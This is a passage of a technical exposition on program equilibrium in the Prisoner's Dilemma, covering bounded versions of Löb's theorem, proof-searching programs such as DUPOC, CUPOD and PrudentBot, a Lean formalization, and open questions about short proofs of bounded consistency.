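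The result also depends on the proof system. Critch and colleagues had in mind any system that meets some general conditions on efficiency, and these conditions don't require it to treat C and D alike. Their conjecture is still unproved for systems that treat C and D differently.

Transposition applies to any program and its mirror image. The simplest such pair is CooperateBot and DefectBot, which play opposite moves. CopyMove, which runs its opponent and returns the same move, contains neither C nor D, so it is its own mirror image. Two copies of CopyMove never return a move when they play each other. If they did, their moves would have to be both equal and opposite, which is a contradiction.

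The theorem doesn't determine what two copies of DUPOC(k) do against each other. It implies only that they do the opposite of two copies of CUPOD(k), their mirror image.

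## Two proof-searching programs facing each other

When DUPOC(k) plays a copy of itself, each copy searches for a proof that the other cooperates. The two copies have the same text and receive the same input, so they make the same move. Either both cooperate and earn 2 each, or both defect and earn 1 each.

There is an intuitive but mistaken argument that both copies defect. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. On this argument, the first copy's proof would have to show that the second copy finds a proof that the first copy finds a proof, and so on forever. Both searches would then fail, because a proof of at most k symbols cannot contain an endless chain of claims.

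If k is large enough, both copies find a proof and cooperate. During several talks, Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% of them wrongly expected the search to run out and the program to defect.

### Why the regress argument fails

The argument wrongly assumes that a proof about DUPOC(k) has to follow its search step by step. A proof that did so would be far too long, because the search goes through every text of at most k symbols. But we can prove that a loop counts to 10^100 without following the count, and S can similarly reason about DUPOC(k) without following the search. From DUPOC(k)'s code alone, S can prove that if there is a proof of at most k symbols that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy, then DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy. This holds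 because the search would find the proof.

Let p(k) be the sentence "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy", and let → stand for "if … then". S can prove □_k p(k) → p(k).

If the copies cooperate, both halves of this conditional are true, and if they defect, both are false. The conditional is true either way, so we can't infer the outcome from its truth alone. But S can also prove the conditional, and by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, that is enough to determine the outcome.

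### Löb's theorem

Let □φ, with no budget, mean that φ has a proof in S of any length. Löb's theorem says:

If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

Since S is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ, but Löb's theorem implies that S can't prove it for every φ. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that S has no proof of 0 = 1. If S proved this claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system like S can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

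Löb's theorem also applies to statements that would come true if somebody proved them. Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses the theorem to argue that the cure must work.

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to FairBot, an idealised DUPOC with no limit on its search. FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ directly from FairBot's definition, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and FairBot cooperates with itself. The same reasoning doesn't work for "FairBot defects against FairBot", because a proof of defection doesn't cause FairBot to defect.

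We can't apply Löb's theorem to DUPOC(k) in this way, because the theorem requires that any proof of cooperation, however long, would lead to cooperation. Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* explains that the code of a bounded program shows this only for short proofs. The search would never reach a proof longer than k symbols, so such a proof would have no effect.

### The bounded version

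Critch proved a version of the theorem for sentences p(k) that depend on a number k. Let f be an increasing function that a program can calculate, and suppose that f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log k. (Logarithms here are to base 2, so log k is roughly the number of binary digits in k.) The theorem says:

If S proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all large enough k, then S proves p(k) for all large enough k.

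The threshold for "large enough" may be higher in the conclusion than in the assumption. For two DUPOCs, f(k) is k, which grows much faster than log k.

The proof uses a sentence ψ(k) that refers to itself. In words, ψ(k) is "If this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)." Logicians can build such a sentence much as programmers build a program that contains its own text. The limit g(k) is much larger than log k but much smaller than f(k). A third function, h(k), lies between g(k) and f(k).

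We also need three rules about the length of proofs:

- **Specialising.** If S proves something for all k at once, it can prove it for one particular k by adding a few copies of that number. This takes about log k symbols.
- **Combining.** A proof of "if φ then χ" and a proof of φ together give a proof of χ. Its length is roughly the sum of the two lengths.
- **Self-checking.** If φ has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that φ has such a proof, by going through it and confirming each step. Critch and colleagues assume that this takes at most a fixed multiple of n symbols.

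S can prove that these rules work, so it can use them in its proofs. Below, g and h are short for g(k) and h(k), and ↔ means "if and only if". I set every constant in the rules to 1 and leave out the few symbols needed to join proofs. S proves each line for all large enough k.

1. ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)). This is how we defined ψ(k).
2. □_(log k) [ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))]. S proves the left-to-right half of line 1 for all k at once, and specialising that proof takes about log k symbols.
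3. □_g ψ(k) → □_(g + log k) [□_g ψ(k) → p(k)]. If ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols, we can combine it with the proof in line 2.
4. □_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k). This is the self-check. If ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols, S can confirm this in at most h symbols.
5. □_g ψ(k) → □_(g + h + log k) p(k). We get this by combining the proofs in lines 3 and 4.
6. □_g ψ(k) → □_f(k) p(k). For large k, the total in line 5 is less than f(k).
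7. □_g ψ(k) → p(k). This follows from line 6 and the theorem's assumption that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).
8. ψ(k). Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so ψ(k) is true.
9. □_g ψ(k). Lines 1 to 8 prove ψ(k) for all large k at once. Specialising that proof takes about log k symbols, which is less than g.
10. p(k). This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The endless chain in the regress argument does not arise, because ψ(k) refers to a proof of itself only once, and we have written that proof by line 8.

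The theorem covers a whole family of sentences. As with DUPOC's proof about CooperateBot, one general proof works for every k, so it fits within g once k is large enough.

### The accounting for a budget of about a million

Critch's formulas make g the square root of f(k) × log k, and h the square root of g × f(k). Suppose that f(k) = k and k = 2^20, or 1,048,576. Then log k is 20, g is about 4,579 and h is about 69,292. With constants of 1, the costs are:

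| Part of the proof | Symbols needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialising the definition of ψ(k) (line 2) | 20 | – |
| Combining it with a proof of ψ(k) (line 3) | 4,599 | – |
| Self-check (line 4) | 4,579 | h = 69,292 |
| Proof of p(k), allowing all of h for the self-check (line 5) | 73,891 | f(k) = 1,048,576 |
| Proof of ψ(k) (line 9) | 20 | g = 4,579 |

The proof of p(k) uses about 7% of the budget. Real constants are larger than 1, but h is about 15 times g, so the self-check would still fit if it took 15 symbols for each symbol of the original proof. If it took 1,000, h would have to be at least 1,000 times g, and with these formulas k would have to be about 45 trillion. The gaps between log k, g, h and f(k) all widen without limit as k grows, so some k is large enough for any constants.

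### Two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect

S proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for every k, where p(k) is the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". By the bounded theorem, S proves p(k) for all large enough k. Since S is sound, the copies cooperate for these k. DUPOC(k) cooperates only after finding a proof of at most k symbols, so such a proof must exist.

For CUPOD, we let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". CUPOD(k) defects if it finds a proof of this within k symbols, so S again proves □_k p(k) → p(k), and two CUPODs defect when k is large enough. With a tiny budget, neither program can prove anything, and both results are reversed:

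| | Budget 10 | Large enough budget |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC against its copy | D, D (1 each) | C, C (2 each) |
| CUPOD against its copy | C, C (2 each) | D, D (1 each) |

Two CUPODs stop cooperating with each other once they can search through enough proofs to predict each other's moves, even though CUPOD looks like the more cooperative program because it cooperates by default.

Two DUPOCs with a large enough budget form a program equilibrium. No program can exploit DUPOC(k), so a player who switches to another program gets at most 2, the payoff they already had. Two CUPODs with a large budget don't form an equilibrium, because either player could earn 3 instead of 1 by switching to Opposite_k, which defects in a way that CUPOD(k) can't prove.

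Program A has no opponent and returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. The same theorem shows that A returns 1 as long as its limit is large enough.

DUPOC can be adapted to work when the opponent's cooperation is only probable. Critch and colleagues describe a version that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large budgets and q of at least 1/2, the probability that two of these programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.95, that is at least 0.9.

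Critch and colleagues think that something similar could happen between institutions. Suppose that two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, and that each has inspected the other's rules and staff. A signed statement predicting that both will cooperate could then be self-fulfilling, even with no penalty for breaking it. But two institutions that cooperate only because neither understands the other might start to defect when they become more transparent. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions should consider moving towards DUPOC-like policies before increasing transparency. This is an analogy rather than a consequence of the theorem, because inspection records are not proofs and a company's staff can ignore its policies.

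### Programs with different code and budgets

DUPOCs don't have to be copies of each other to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show this with two separately written FairBots. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". From the two programs' code, S proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B, which would make both programs cooperate. So S proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

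With budgets, we have to leave some room for the steps that derive A and B separately from "A and B". Suppose that one DUPOC has budget k and the other has budget 2k. If "A and B" has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, then for large k, A and B each have a proof of at most k symbols, and each program finds the one it needs. The bounded theorem then applies with f(k) = k/2.

Critch and colleagues use the same f(k) for DUPOC against a program called CIMCIC, which searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". The two programs search for proofs of different statements, but a short proof that both cooperate would meet both programs' conditions for cooperating, so they cooperate when k is large.

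If the two budgets are unrelated, one program can also be too long for the other to read. A program that writes out a budget of 2^10,000,000 in full contains about ten million binary digits, too many for an opponent with a budget of a million symbols.

Critch remedies this by extending the budget to k + G(ℓ) symbols, which grows with the length ℓ of the opponent's text. A program with parameter k is G-fair if, for every opponent, S can prove that the program cooperates with the opponent if there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates with the program.

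If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both of their parameters exceed some threshold. Their parameters and code can otherwise be as different as we like.

DUPOC is G-fair if we extend its budget to k + G(ℓ), because it cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CooperateBot is also G-fair, since it cooperates with everyone, but DefectBot is not.

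If S is sound and proves that an opponent cooperates with CUPOD, then it doesn't also prove that the opponent defects, so CUPOD cooperates, as a fair program should. But to prove this for every k, S would have to prove that it never proves both that an opponent cooperates and that the same opponent defects, and S can't prove that it is free of contradictions. CUPOD is therefore not G-fair, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. This fits Duclaux and colleagues' result that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates.

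### From a forum puzzle to a theorem

Cooperation based on Löb's theorem began as an online puzzle. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev posted *AI cooperation in practice*, in which he asked what program A returns and whether a pair of programs cooperates. Each program in the pair searches for a proof that both return the same value, and returns 1 if it finds one. The two may use different proof systems and search limits. Slepnev, who had been studying the subject for only four days, tentatively answered that A returns 1 and the pair cooperates.

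In May 2012 Slepnev posted a draft, *loebian cooperation version 2*, which defines a set of programs in which any two cooperate. Like the G-fair programs, they don't need to share any code. The draft relies on a bounded version of Löb's theorem but leaves the space for its proof blank. In the comments, Slepnev says it was "surprisingly tricky" to find a formulation that works.

Barasz and colleagues published the result for unbounded programs in 2014 and credited Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. They said that their theorems would also hold for programs with limits, because bounded versions of Löb's theorem were well known among logicians. But Critch complained in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that the "agents" in the 2014 paper were not algorithms. Critch's own theorem followed in 2016. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes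 that infinite computing resources do not cause the strange behaviour.

Barasz and colleagues were right about FairBot, but it isn't clear that all their other programs have bounded versions that behave the same way. In 2022 Critch and colleagues still considered this an open question. The question is harder for programs such as PrudentBot, which also has to prove that an opponent's search fails.

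### Could real programs cooperate this way?

Nobody has calculated how large k has to be, and Critch and colleagues list tracking the required proof lengths as an open problem, so we don't know whether two copies of DUPOC(10^9) cooperate. The calculation with constants of 1 suggests that a million symbols might be plenty, but a realistic self-check could change that a lot.

Even if the threshold is low, a search through every text in alphabetical order would never reach the proof in practice. In the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev guesses that the proof would have a length of about 10,000, which would mean trying about 2^10,000 texts. Another commenter estimates that a computer the size of the universe could try every text only up to a length of about 500.

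Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they find it in a fraction of a second. The details of that proof depend on how the programs are written, so programs written by different people would need a cleverer search. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave building them as an open problem.

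This reply works only when there is a proof to find. Slepnev notes that against a program that always defects, the search has to run to the end. Having DUPOC stop and defect as soon as it finds a proof that its opponent defects might save time, but then a proof of cooperation would no longer guarantee that it cooperates, because it might find a proof of defection first. S can't rule this out for every k, so the bounded theorem would no longer apply. A practical DUPOC could therefore cooperate quickly with its copy but take longer than the age of the universe to defect against DefectBot.

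Each player also relies on a proof system. If DUPOC's system contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement, and with a large enough budget DUPOC would cooperate with DefectBot. If the opponent always halts, the system's consistency is enough to rule out a false proof of cooperation. When such an opponent defects, Peano Arithmetic can prove it by listing the steps of the run, so a consistent system that includes Peano Arithmetic can't also prove that the opponent cooperates.

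Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, for example when one assumes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes that it is inconsistent. A shared core that can carry out Löb's argument is enough.

### Checking the theorem by computer

In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues formalized the bounded theorem and DUPOC's cooperation with itself in Lean. Their whole project has about 159,000 lines of code, written over about two months. To trust the results, a reader needs to check only a small part of it, including ten basic definitions.

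About 96,000 of these lines deal with the self-check in line 4. Critch and colleagues assumed that S can check a proof of n symbols in a fixed multiple of n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues prove, for their own system, that the number of symbols needed is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in n. Before this proof, their versions of the bounded theorem and of DUPOC's cooperation were conditional on this step.

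With a bound of n^16, k = 2^20 and g = 4,579, the self-check could take more than 10^58 symbols, compared with a budget of about a million. The theorem still holds because g can be much smaller. It only has to exceed a multiple of log k, so we could make it (log k)². The self-check then takes at most (log k)^32 symbols, again with constants of 1. This equals k when k is 2^256, or about 10^77, and is less than k for any larger k.

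DUPOC may need a budget smaller than 10^77, because the polynomial is only an upper limit on the work required, and Critch and colleagues expect realistic proof systems to check proofs in linear time. But the bound is too weak to show that DUPOC cooperates with its copy at any budget we could use.

The formalization also revealed an error. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID(k), which searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. As an easy exercise, they ask what happens when it plays CooperateBot, and they answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k, DIMCID(k) defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

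The reason is Löb's theorem again. In logic, "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects" is automatically true when "I cooperate" is false. So adding a few symbols to a proof that DIMCID defects gives a proof of the sentence it is looking for, which would make it defect. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling, whatever the opponent does. The paper containing the exercise shows a good command of the bounded theorem and uses it elsewhere, so it is easy to see why Duclaux and colleagues wanted a computer to check these arguments.

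### A simpler route to cooperation

Critch and colleagues concede that the proof of the bounded theorem may be unsatisfying, because ψ(k) is hard to relate to what the programs do. They ask whether a proof of Löb's theorem could avoid using ψ by referring to itself directly, beginning with "This proof is a proof of φ".

Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, avoids ψ by changing the programs. Let x be the sentence "both programs cooperate". Instead of looking for a proof that its opponent cooperates, each program looks for a proof of □x → x, and cooperates if it finds one. From the code of two such programs, S can prove □(□x → x) → x. The lemma says that S then proves x. Its proof is short:

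1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, then "if □x, then x" is also true.
2. □x → □(□x → x). By line 1, we can turn any proof of x into a proof of □x → x.
3. □x → x. This follows from line 2 and what we know about the programs.
4. □(□x → x). We have just proved line 3, so S can prove that it has a proof.
5. x. This follows from line 4 and what we know about the programs.

The lemma doesn't replace Löb's theorem for DUPOC, because DUPOC's code gives us only line 3, and we still need the theorem to get from there to x.

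With budgets, the lemma lets us avoid the general self-check that took up 96,000 lines of Lean. Suppose each program searches up to k symbols for a proof of □_j x → x, where j is slightly less than k. Line 2 then needs only a few more symbols than the proof of x it starts from, and line 4 concerns one proof that we have already written.

But these programs may be easier to exploit than DUPOC. Against DefectBot, x is false, so □_j x → x is true only because x has no proof of at most j symbols. If a program could prove this within its budget of k symbols, it would cooperate with DefectBot and earn 0. It could do so if k symbols were enough to list every text of up to j symbols and show that none is a proof of x. When j is only slightly less than k, the list is far too long, and the program is safe unless there is a much shorter proof that x has no proof of at most j symbols.

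## Proving that another program's search has failed

The programs based on Payor's lemma are safe from DefectBot only if there is no short proof that a certain search finds nothing within its budget. We call a proof of this kind a failure certificate. In other matchups, the lack of a failure certificate is a problem. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so proving that it will defect requires proving that the search fails. The same is true of every move a program makes by default. The bounded version of Löb's theorem doesn't help directly, because it proves statements that a successful search would make true.

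### Three statements about a failed search

Let φ be the sentence that a program is trying to prove within budget k. Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing three statements:

- The search fails: φ has no proof of at most k symbols.
- S refutes φ: "not φ" has a proof of at most k symbols.
- S certifies the failure: S proves that φ has no proof of at most k symbols.

Since S is sound, the search for a proof of φ fails whenever S refutes φ or proves that the search fails. But a search can also fail when S cannot refute φ. For example, DUPOC(10) finds no proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and S cannot refute this claim because CooperateBot does cooperate.

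S has a short proof that DefectBot defects, which refutes the sentence that DUPOC(k) searches for. We can conclude that the search fails, because a sound system never proves both a sentence and its negation. But S can't prove its own soundness, so a proof in S that the search fails has to rule out a contradiction among S's own proofs, at least among those of up to about k symbols.

Every failed search has a certificate, since S can check every text of at most k symbols and confirm that none proves φ. But this certificate is far too long for a program with budget k to use. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that the number of possible proofs to check grows exponentially with the limit on their length.

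### A search whose failure costs more than its budget

For some failed searches, no proof of the failure fits within the search's own length limit. For example, Opposite_k plays C only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it plays D. It plays D, but no proof within that limit shows this.

Suppose S has a certificate of m symbols for Opposite_k's search. Adding a few lines about the program's code ("if the search finds nothing, return D") turns the certificate into a proof that Opposite_k plays D. That proof must have more than k symbols, so m can be smaller than k by at most the length of the added lines. Duclaux and colleagues, who call this program AntiBot, conclude that no general rule can guarantee a certificate within budget k for every failed search with budget k.

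The halting argument also applies here, even though every program halts. Opposite_k defeats a proof search the same way D_h defeats a decider. Nothing about Opposite_k is undecidable, since S can prove its move, but the proof takes more than k symbols, so a player with a budget of k can't use it.

### How long is a proof of bounded consistency?

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S can prove Con(n) for each particular n by checking the finitely many proofs of at most n symbols, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove that Con(n) holds for every n.

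We can use Opposite_n to see why a proof of Con(n) needs at least some fixed power of n symbols, as Friedman and Pudlák proved:

1. Suppose that S had a proof of at most n symbols that Opposite_n plays D. Opposite_n would find it and play C.
2. S could then also prove that Opposite_n plays C, by checking the proof that the search found. Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction of at most m symbols, where m is some fixed power of n.
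3. S can carry out this reasoning in a few lines. From Con(m), it can therefore quickly derive that Opposite_n plays D.
4. No proof of at most n symbols shows that Opposite_n plays D, so a proof of Con(m) can't be much shorter than n.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that checking a proof of n symbols in their system takes at most n^16 symbols. If it takes that many, m is about n^16, and a proof of Con(m) needs at least about m^(1/16) symbols, which is only 10 when m is 10^16. The bound rises if checking takes fewer symbols. Pudlák explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) that the higher bound of n/(log n)² applies to systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object once it has shown that one exists.

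Pudlák also found an upper bound. Peano Arithmetic can prove its own version of Con(n) with a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of n, so the proof doesn't have to go through every text. A proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and Peano Arithmetic can define truth for such formulas. It can then prove that every line is true, which rules out a contradiction. For some systems with finitely many axioms and the naming rule, Pudlák reduced the bound to a fixed multiple of n. That result doesn't cover Peano Arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms.

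These bounds aren't precise enough for program games, where the question is whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no answer. If n is a million and every constant is 1, the better lower bound requires about 2,500 symbols, while an upper bound of n² would allow a trillion. Even a factor of two, which hardly matters in a theorem about powers of n, can change a program's move, because a proof of 2n symbols is too long for a program with budget n.

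The answer may also depend on how the system writes its proofs. *Goedel's Second*, a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, calls what is known about particular systems used in practice "rather unclear", especially for actual numbers.

Pudlák's main conjectures are about how long S's proofs must be to show that a stronger system has no short contradiction. For example, let PA+1 be Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Pudlák expects that when Peano Arithmetic proves that PA+1 has no contradiction of up to n symbols, no fixed power of n bounds the length of the proof. Proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be very hard. Freund and Pakhomov showed that a fixed power of n is enough if the added axiom is instead "slow consistency", a weaker statement that Peano Arithmetic still can't prove. These proof lengths matter for a player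 whose opponent searches for proofs in a stronger system, because proving that the search fails can require proving that the stronger system has no short contradiction.

### DUPOC against a program that defects only against CUPOD

Duclaux and colleagues give a simple matchup that depends on the bounded consistency problem. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CUPOD(k):

```
def CupodTrollBot_k(opponent_text):
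    if proof_search(k, "opponent is CUPOD_k"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

When CupodTrollBot plays DUPOC(k), it looks for a proof that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k). They are different programs, so the search fails whatever its budget, and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DUPOC(k) is therefore looking for a proof of a true statement, that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search with budget k failed, so DUPOC(k) has to prove that failure within its own budget of k symbols.

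The obvious difference between DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) doesn't help. S can quickly refute "DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k)" by comparing their code numbers, but that refutation doesn't certify that a search for a proof of the statement fails. If CupodTrollBot compared the texts directly instead of searching for a proof, it would make the same moves, and DUPOC(k) could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates for large enough k.

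To see the connection with Con(n), suppose that DUPOC(k) does find a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

1. S can add that CupodTrollBot's search failed, because otherwise CupodTrollBot would have defected.
2. If S contained a contradiction, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of any sentence, including "DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k)".
3. If that contradiction were slightly shorter than k symbols, CupodTrollBot's search would therefore have succeeded.
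4. So S has proved that it contains no contradiction of up to almost k symbols.

The extra lines add few symbols, since their length comes mainly from writing out the number k. S would therefore have proved Con(n), for an n just below k, in just over k symbols.

If no such proof of Con(n) exists, DUPOC(k) defects and earns 3, while CupodTrollBot earns 0. If DUPOC(k) finds its proof, both cooperate and earn 2. A proof of Con(n) in about n symbols would not quite guarantee cooperation, because DUPOC(k)'s proof might still be a few symbols over its length limit.

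The outcome is unknown only when the two budgets are fairly similar. If DUPOC's budget is a high enough power of CupodTrollBot's, Pudlák's upper bound shows that the certificate fits within DUPOC's budget, and both programs cooperate. If CupodTrollBot's budget is a high enough power of DUPOC's, the lower bound shows that the certificate is too long for DUPOC to find, and DUPOC defects.

### PrudentBot

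DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, although it could defect and earn 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw in FairBot, the unbounded version of DUPOC. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't, and nobody would reward such a virus by deliberately infecting their friends.

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

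PrudentBot includes the check on DefectBot because its test has to involve some third program. Suppose a program's decision depends only on what it can prove about its own match, and that it provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return. This test can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so the program has to cooperate with CooperateBot too.

In the unbounded version, PrudentBot uses Peano Arithmetic to prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and PA+1 to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano Arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it has no such proof, because that would prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can prove it in a few lines. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it. If it used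 Peano Arithmetic for both checks, it would no longer cooperate with its copies. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues add in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that using an even stronger system for the DefectBot check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no extra risk.

Critch and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that makes both checks in S with budget k. These are some of its results for large k, with PrudentBot's move first and all programs using the same budget:

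| Opponent | If the certificates don't fit | If the certificates fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| DUPOC | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| A copy of itself | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD | D, C | D, D |

If the certificates don't fit, PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues list, including itself. It then makes the same moves as DefectBot against these programs, but it can earn more because CUPOD can prove that DefectBot defects and can't prove that PrudentBot's search fails. CUPOD therefore cooperates with PrudentBot and earns 0. A bounded PrudentBot therefore exists, but we don't know whether this version cooperates with any of the 14 programs.

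Barasz and colleagues' claim that their theorems also hold for bounded programs might still be true under a different design. If the DefectBot check used S with the added axiom that S is consistent, the certificate for DUPOC(k) would need only a few lines and the digits of k. If the check used S alone, a budget of some fixed power of k should be enough, by Pudlák's upper bound. In both designs, an opponent like DUPOC(k) would still have to prove within its own budget that PrudentBot's check succeeds.

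### Programs that look for a conditional

CIMCIC(k) looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Although each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other's, two copies cooperate with each other for large k, for the same reason that DUPOC and CIMCIC do.

DIMCID(k) looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects". When k is large, it defects against every program, because its defection is self-fulfilling. This also answers another of the questions from 2022, which was what DUPOC(k) does against DIMCID(k). DUPOC(k) finds no proof that DIMCID(k) cooperates, so it defects too. DUPOC(k)'s search has to fail for this to happen, but neither program has to prove that it fails.

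CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k) is harder. CUPOD(k) never exploits its opponent, which leaves three outcomes:

- CIMCIC(k) finds its proof, and both cooperate.
- CIMCIC(k) finds nothing, CUPOD(k) proves that CIMCIC(k) defects, and both defect.
- Neither finds a proof, so CUPOD(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if either program found its proof, S could prove Con(n) in about n symbols. So they reduced the problem to the bounded consistency problem, but didn't solve it.

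CIMCIC(k) and CUPOD(k) could both defect only if CUPOD(k)'s proof that CIMCIC(k) defects happened to be almost k symbols long. "If I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates" is automatically true when CIMCIC(k) defects, so adding a little text to CUPOD(k)'s proof would produce the proof that CIMCIC(k) is looking for. If the longer proof fit within k symbols, CIMCIC(k) would find it and cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood.

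### Which results depend on the open question

Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program against a copy of itself. They determined the outcome of 69 pairings for large budgets. The other nine all involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, and their outcomes depend on whether a failure certificate fits within the budget. If it doesn't, DUPOC or CIMCIC defects while its opponent cooperates.

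By convention, Duclaux and colleagues report these nine pairs as if the certificates don't fit, but they also repeat their main experiments with the opposite assumption. In one experiment, they simulated populations of eight programs, in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation when the certificates were assumed not to fit, compared with 959 when they were assumed to fit. The other 41 were still defecting at the end of the simulation.

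Cooperation spreads less reliably when DUPOC can prove more. The likely reason is that DUPOC then cooperates with two programs it would otherwise exploit, earning 2 instead of 3 against each, so it spreads more slowly when it is rare. The assumption about what DUPOC can prove completely changes what happens in some individual matches, but it makes little difference to most populations.

Of the ten open problems that Critch and colleagues listed in 2022, Duclaux and colleagues report progress on four:

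| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| DUPOC against CUPOD | Settled for the proof system S |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | Reduced to questions about bounded consistency |
| DUPOC against DIMCID | Settled: both defect for large k |
| A bounded PrudentBot | Built, but its cooperation depends on certificates |

The other six problems are broader. They include finding a more direct proof of Löb's theorem, identifying conditions under which populations evolve to reward legible cooperation, and building a pair of DUPOCs that can cooperate on an ordinary computer. Two more involve tracking proof lengths, first in a general theory and then in an existing program that calculates outcomes for unbounded players.

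The last one requires a program that plays a game with a third move, E for "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The program, CDEBot, should first look for a proof that both players cooperate. If it finds none, it should look for a proof that both defect, and if it doesn't find that either, it should encroach. Critch and colleagues want it to reach mutual defection with EUPOD(k), which encroaches unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

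CDEBot defects only after its search for mutual cooperation has failed, so a proof that it defects must show that the search failed. A separate certificate for each budget wouldn't be enough to apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem in its usual form, because S has to prove the theorem's assumption for all large k at once. Here, S would have to prove that the search fails at every large budget. If S were inconsistent, the search would succeed at some budget and at every larger one, so S would be proving its own consistency, which it can't do.

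## Comparing or running the opponent's program instead of proving

A program can compare the opponent's text with its own, or run the opponent and see which move it makes. Neither method searches for proofs, so the program doesn't need failure certificates.

### Comparing texts

Tennenholtz's program from 2004 uses the first method:

```
def CopyCheck(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text == my_text:
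        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Two copies of the program that compares source text form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate. Oesterheld finds the same program in papers by Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988). The comparison takes about as many steps as the text has symbols, and neither player has to trust a proof system.

Comparing texts can sustain many other outcomes. Suppose the players agree that Row will always cooperate and Column will defect a quarter of the time. Row then earns 1.5 on average and Column earns 2.25. Each player submits a program that follows the agreement if the other text is exactly the agreed one, and defects otherwise. A player who submits a different program earns at most 1, so neither gains by doing so.

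Tennenholtz proved a general version, which economists call a folk theorem. In every game, an equilibrium between programs can give the players any average payoffs they could produce by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. The minimax payoff is the most a player can secure when all the others try to minimize that player's payoff, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld has mixed feelings about such theorems because they also allow equilibria that are barely better for a player than being punished.

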